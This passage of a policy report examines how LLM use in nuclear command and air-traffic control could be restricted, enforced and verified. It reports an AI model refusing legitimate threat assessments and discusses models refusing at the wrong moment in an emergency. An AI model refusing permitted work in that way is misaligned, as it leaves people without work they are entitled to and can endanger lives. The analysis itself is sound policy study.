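An AI company can write a contract that bans a specific use, but it then has to detect violations. That is hard on a classified network, where the company may not see the prompts. The customer can also reject the clause and buy from someone else. In February, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. It is unclear whether the act could force an AI company to remove a restriction or retrain a model.

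Training a model to decline certain requests works even when nobody from the company is watching. But the model has only the information the customer sends. A request to rank three strike plans could come from a university war game or a command post, and an officer could remove the details that show which. Broad refusals also block legitimate work, as Claude's refusal of threat assessments suggests. The government can then demand a more permissive version or, after the September ruling, cite the built-in refusals as a reason to exclude the supplier.

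A model's refusal at the wrong moment can be dangerous. It could hold back a genuine launch order or delay an air-traffic controller while two aircraft converge. A model that might refuse in an emergency is a poor choice for either job, whatever its maker's reasons.

The third method is to keep control of deployment. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it and switch it off, which it can't do after handing over a copy. OpenAI said it would supply the Pentagon through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Google Cloud's standard terms let Google suspend a customer immediately for prohibited uses. A military can respond by demanding its own copy or a guarantee of uninterrupted service, with good reason, because the company or someone who broke into its systems could also switch off a vital use.

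Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken all three methods. Meta forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of managing a city's electric grid. But Meta acknowledges that it can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, and users can remove much of the model's safety training. If Meta learned that someone had breached its licence, it could sue. But when the federal government uses a work without permission, American law generally allows the copyright owner to claim only money, and a lawsuit would be even less of a threat to a foreign military.

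Newer open models may not have a restrictive licence. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model, though a usage policy still applies, according to Baseten's *Meta AI*.

### Who should decide?

The main argument against letting AI companies veto government uses is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in its principles for government work, which state that OpenAI "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". A company that can block dangerous uses could also block necessary ones, perhaps to protect sales in another country.

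A satellite company has already refused a military use of its service. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink internet coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, because he feared that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. People disagree about whether he prevented a disaster or let down a country under attack, but they can agree that it was strange for one businessman to make that decision.

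On the other hand, AI companies know things about their models that customers don't, such as how often a model invents facts or changes its answer when someone rewords the question. An engineer who thinks a part will fail should refuse to certify it, even if the buyer is a government. A company that declines to sell also isn't controlling the government, which can still buy from a competitor or build its own model. The Pentagon's label restricts what other contractors may use, which goes further than taking its own business elsewhere.

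Anthropic can test how reliably Claude identifies a target, but it probably knows much less than the Pentagon about how a command post would check the answer. A company's objection therefore deserves most weight when it concerns measured failures, and less when it concerns whether a military operation is wise. Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons largely on grounds of reliability, and against mass surveillance more on grounds of rights. Legislatures and courts are better placed to settle questions about rights, though a company can still decline to take part in surveillance.

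### Delay, redirection and prevention

Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies could supply a certain use and that each has a 70% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is:

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or about 17%

Any given company would probably refuse, but if the companies decided independently, the customer would still find a willing supplier about 83% of the time. In reality, their decisions are linked. One company's refusal makes the contract more valuable to the others, but a limit shared by the whole industry makes a united refusal more likely. OpenAI said that several other leading developers generally share its three limits. If a good enough open-weight model exists, however, the customer can use it without any company's consent.

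The 2026 dispute is mostly a case of redirection. Anthropic's refusal meant that Pentagon staff had to spend time removing Claude from their work and learning other tools, but the military kept its access to leading models. The refusal may also have influenced OpenAI's terms, since their limits cover both uses that Anthropic had excluded. No public evidence shows that the refusal prevented a particular use, but if it did, secrecy would probably hide that.

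Refusal could achieve more in air-traffic control. A control centre could buy or download a general-purpose LLM against its maker's wishes, but without the maker's records it would struggle to produce the evidence about training data that European guidance expects. It could train its own model, but that would take far longer than switching suppliers. Missing records would be less of an obstacle in the United States, where the FAA assesses its own systems and could decide to accept less evidence.

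## How could a restriction be written, enforced and checked?

A state can enforce a restriction on its own systems fairly well, but no known design would let a rival confirm that a nuclear command post has no language model in it. A restriction could ban a function, ban a class of model, ban a connection, or allow use only after proof of safety, and each of these four main designs leaves a different gap.

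Two hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In the warning case, an LLM summarizes satellite and radar reports in a paragraph for the officer who assesses a possible missile attack. In the reroute case, an LLM suggests that an airliner turn left to avoid a storm, and a controller decides whether to tell the pilot.

### Ban a function

The shortest rule would bar AI from ordering a nuclear launch or issuing instructions to keep aircraft apart. In Stars and Stripes, a US military newspaper, retired Air Force colonel Rob Maness calls AI in a president's nuclear decisions "reckless technological overreach". The digital-rights group EFF wants governments to deny computers the ability to launch nuclear weapons and to add safeguards against launch orders faked with generative AI.

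Neither Maness nor EFF supports total exclusion, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. Maness recommends "improved intelligence fusion", which could easily include the warning case. EFF wants the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, although in 2018 it advised militaries to keep machine learning out of most command and intelligence work for the time being.

A function ban would permit both invented cases, because a person makes the decision in each. A developer can exploit this by adding an "accept" button to almost any automatic system and arguing that the person who presses it issued the order. States have no agreed answer to this argument. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity on what governments mean by "human in the loop" or "human control".

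Other terms could also be ambiguous or too narrow. A left turn around a storm may also take the airliner towards or away from another aircraft, so whether it counts as a separation instruction could depend on the traffic at that moment. A ban on ordering a launch would not cover a nuclear-armed drone that picks its own target after a person launches it. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes such weapons and automated retaliation as highly risky. A drafter would need to name both in the restriction.

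The US Air Force already has a more exact version in its *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). The criteria are mandatory for anyone who builds or changes this software, though officials can approve exceptions. Every signal that arms or launches a weapon must begin with an authorised person's action. The software needs two distinct human confirmations before the final step, and a single human action must be enough to cancel. Designers should also avoid any system that prepares a weapon automatically unless someone stops it, since that would leave the human merely "on the loop". Engineers can test whether software meets these requirements, which they can't do with a phrase like "meaningful human control".

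The manual covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or monitor a weapon, and software that connects to it. It doesn't list early-warning summaries, so an LLM used for them would probably not be covered unless it exchanged data with covered software. Air Force staff were rewriting the manual in June 2025, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), so a newer edition may cover different software.

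A function ban gives up little in nuclear command, where hardly anyone wants the forbidden uses. In aviation, it would rule out automated separation of aircraft, even by narrow, well-tested software. If the drafters defined AI broadly, the ban might also cover the newest collision-avoidance devices, which choose their instructions from tables that a computer optimised in advance.

### Ban a class of model

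A rule that no LLM may run anywhere in either system would forbid both cases. Shanahan argues that no simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis, and that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof of harm does not justify going ahead. His own proposal, to disclose AI's contributions, is milder than a ban.

Official advice comes close to a restriction for the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and water plants. In 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. The advice is not binding, and it allows for LLMs in the offices, where they can work on data exported from the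 equipment.

To ban LLMs, a drafter has to define them. Many models handle speech and images as well as text, and a program that only transcribes pilots' calls may share much of an LLM's design. A limit on the number of parameters would be easy to apply, but developers could stay under it by using a smaller and possibly less reliable model.

The drafter also has to define where the restricted system ends. An intelligence office just outside nuclear command could run the LLM on the same warning reports and email the resulting paragraph to the officer. The officer would then read the same LLM-written text, even though the model ran outside the restricted system.

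This design sacrifices the most. Controllers would lose software that checks pilots' read-backs, and missile technicians would lose plain-English searches of their maintenance records, but an image classifier that is just as hard to inspect could remain in use. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that excluding certain kinds of model creates a false sense of security, because the exclusion doesn't show that the remaining system is safe. They are right if the ban is the only safeguard. The design's advantage is that a purchasing officer can apply it without estimating any probabilities.

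### Ban a connection

A rule could ban any electronic path from an LLM's output to the networks that carry launch orders or send instructions to cockpits, without restricting the model itself.

The simplest method is physical isolation, with no cable or radio link between the LLM's network and the protected one. If the LLM needs live data, engineers can install a one-way link. A transmitter on the protected side sends light down an optical fibre to the LLM's side, which has only a detector, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software does. The sender therefore gets no confirmation that the data arrived, and has to send the data repeatedly or add codes that let the receiver repair errors. CISA recommends a similar arrangement, in which the control network pushes data out and the AI has no lasting access to that network.

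In the warning case, the LLM could read the sensor reports and show its paragraph on a separate screen, but it could not alter the sensor displays or send anything onwards. In the reroute case, the controller would read the suggestion and speak it to the pilot or type it into another system. That takes longer than a click and adds a chance of mistyping, which is the main drawback of this design.

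The rule is hard to word when a person carries the LLM's output from one system to the other. If an officer who reads the output on a screen counts as part of a "path", the rule bans all advice. If not, a commander can evade it by having a clerk retype whatever the LLM writes. A technician could also undo the separation by plugging a laptop into both networks for an hour of maintenance.

Two-person authentication guards against some of this. Launch crews compare an incoming order with secret codes, and two people have to agree that it is genuine, so even a perfectly worded fake fails without the right code. One operator could give both confirmations in the Air Force's software manual, so they don't replace two-person authentication. But a valid code shows only who sent the order, not whether the sender's information was true.

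Isolating language models from weapons systems cannot solve the problem either. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns of flawed language models and of adversaries who corrupt the data. Both could affect the officer in the warning case even without a connection to a weapon, and the false report about the Chinese ship needed no such connection.

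### Allow use only after proof of safety

Saltini and Pan would regulate the result instead of the technology, as American regulators eventually did with nuclear power. Early rules listed the safety features a reactor must have. After a large study in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators increasingly calculated how likely each chain of failures was. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The regulator explains the approach with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but may use any mechanism to do so.

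For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. Analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, using invented figures for the warning case, that the LLM makes up a threat once in 20 years. An automatic comparison with the sensors misses 1% of these, officers checking the original data miss 1% of what remains, and a leader who receives the false warning launches 1% of the time:

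0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000005, or one in 20 million per year

That uses half the limit and leaves the rest for every other way an accident could begin. If the officers read only the summary and miss half the invented threats, the risk rises to one in 400,000, or 25 times the limit.

Some of these figures can be measured. If officers caught all of 300 planted threats, the earlier formula for error-free trials would put their miss rate at about 1% at most. But no exercise can establish how often a president would launch on a false warning. History doesn't help much, because 80 years without an accidental launch rule out only annual risks above roughly 3.7%, which is more than 300,000 times the proposed limit.

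An official who wants the LLM can therefore evade this rule with favourable guesses, or by treating safeguards as independent when they rely on the same data. The rule must also specify whether a launch is "accidental" when a president orders it deliberately because of a false summary. Saltini and Pan admit that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, and they would keep layers of redundant safeguards regardless. The burden of proof then matters a great deal, because the LLM in the warning case stays out for the foreseeable future if the buyer must prove it safe, but probably goes in if critics must prove it dangerous.

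The reroute case is more promising, since developers can test suggestions against recorded traffic, and a separate program can check each one for conflicts. Aviation approval already works roughly this way. The drawbacks are delay and the expense of retesting whenever the model changes.

Herbert Lin's five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* amount to managing the use of AI without setting a numerical limit. He would keep humans at the centre, judge AI together with a state's whole nuclear posture, expect little from international agreements, have each state restrain its own risky uses, and use AI to strengthen human control where possible. His tests for a lower-risk use include whether businesses are pursuing something similar and whether an independent safeguard could limit the worst outcome. He doesn't combine the tests into a score, but he thinks a use makes more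 sense the more of them it meets.

The reroute case does well on these tests because airlines already use comparable planning software and the controller can ignore a bad suggestion. The warning case does badly because the stakes are very high, the officer has only minutes, and nobody knows the truth until later. A government that applied Lin's tests honestly might reject the warning LLM even without a ban.

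The answer depends on a state's nuclear posture, though, because the same misleading paragraph would do less harm in a state whose missiles could survive an attack. Managed use would also keep some benefits that exclusion would lose, such as the extra minutes a leader might gain from faster warning analysis. Lin also suggests using AI to flag warning signs about people cleared to handle nuclear weapons, or to recognise them by their walk at a secure door. The weakness of managed use is that the officials who want a tool usually also judge whether it is safe.

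### Purchases, reports and reviews

Whichever design a government chooses, operators can still end up with AI by buying an ordinary product that contains it. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. It recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and where the models run, warn customers if the AI is found to give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. Operators also need a way to go back to conventional automation or manual work.

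The Air Force manual is stricter about updates. Only certified versions of nuclear weapon software may enter service, and testers can compare the installed copy with the certified one bit by bit. A cloud chatbot that its maker revises every few weeks could not meet that requirement.

Incident reports show whether a restriction is working. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers report their own mistakes, with some protection from punishment. Nuclear commands could share classified reports of AI errors in the same way, instead of relying on press reports. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials in all nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

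NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes a fail-safe review as a periodic examination of a state's whole nuclear weapon system for ways someone could use a weapon by accident or without authority. It might strengthen measures such as the two-person rule and coded locks on the weapons. Congress required an independent American review in 2022, and it ended in 2024, more than a year before the Pentagon gave its staff chatbots through GenAI.mil.

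The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) now urges every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that cover AI. It argues that older reviews could assume systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately, but that these assumptions may not hold for AI. It also points out that developers of advanced models and nuclear operators seldom understand each other's fields, so a review team would need both. In the warning case, such a team could insert a fictitious missile into the LLM's summary and see how far up the chain of command the false report went.

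The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) also calls on all nuclear-armed countries to strengthen their safeguards, and names AI in attack warning as a danger. Reviews are attractive because a state can begin one without negotiating with others. But each state would examine itself, mostly in secret, and a review every few years would miss many software changes.

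### Why a satellite cannot count software

Arms control treaties limited things a rival could see. Satellites photographed missile silos and submarines under construction, and New START let inspectors visit a base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Lin points out that AI development, by contrast, happens indoors and mostly in civilian companies.

Visiting a command post would not show whether it uses a language model either. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The hosts could delete it before the inspectors arrived and copy it back that evening. Lin adds that inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and that the owner could disguise the code's purpose. Probably no state would grant enough access for inspectors to be sure, because of the same secrecy that already makes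 a treaty difficult.

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be fundamentally unverifiable. That seems right for proving that an LLM is absent. Rivals could still exchange information that makes an accident less likely:

- They could compare definitions, safety rules and methods for testing officers with false warnings. Partner organisations of NTI have held fail-safe workshops with experts in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, and APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from an Asia-Pacific security network, reports that each produced an agreed summary.
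- They could announce missile tests in advance, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in 1988. This helps officers recognise a false alarm whatever software they use.
- They could watch for launches together. Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that date errors would disrupt computers, Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado and monitored shared warning data.
- They could exchange digital fingerprints of their launch software. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal the contents. After an accident, a state could show the file to prove that it had not changed, though not that the command post had been running it.

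A ban on connections is a little easier to inspect, because a one-way link is a physical object. Two states could test the same design in a neutral laboratory, but neither could confirm that the other had installed it everywhere.

A restriction is easier to check in air-traffic control than in nuclear command because far less is secret. A regulator can enter a control centre, read the safety assessment, watch the LLM propose reroutes, demand the system's records and suspend its use. ICAO also audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. No nuclear-armed state would accept the same for its command system. Inspection is weaker where one agency both runs and inspects air-traffic control, as the FAA does.

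In the table, "enforceability" means a government's ability to apply the rule to its own systems, and "verifiability" means a nuclear rival's ability to check compliance. An aviation regulator could check all four designs much more easily than a rival could.

| Design | Clarity | Enforceability | Verifiability | Cost in lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a function | High for launch orders, low for advice and reroutes | High if the software requires human action | Very low | Low |
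| Ban all LLMs | Medium, since both "LLM" and the system's boundary need definitions | High for purchases, low for summaries written elsewhere | Very low | High |
| Ban a connection | High for cables, low for people who retype output | High, because inspectors can trace the links | Low, though rivals could test a shared design | Low to medium, mainly slower work |
| Require proof of safety | High for the limit itself, low for the estimates behind it | Medium in aviation, low in nuclear command | Very low, though rivals could compare methods | Medium, mainly delay and repeated testing |
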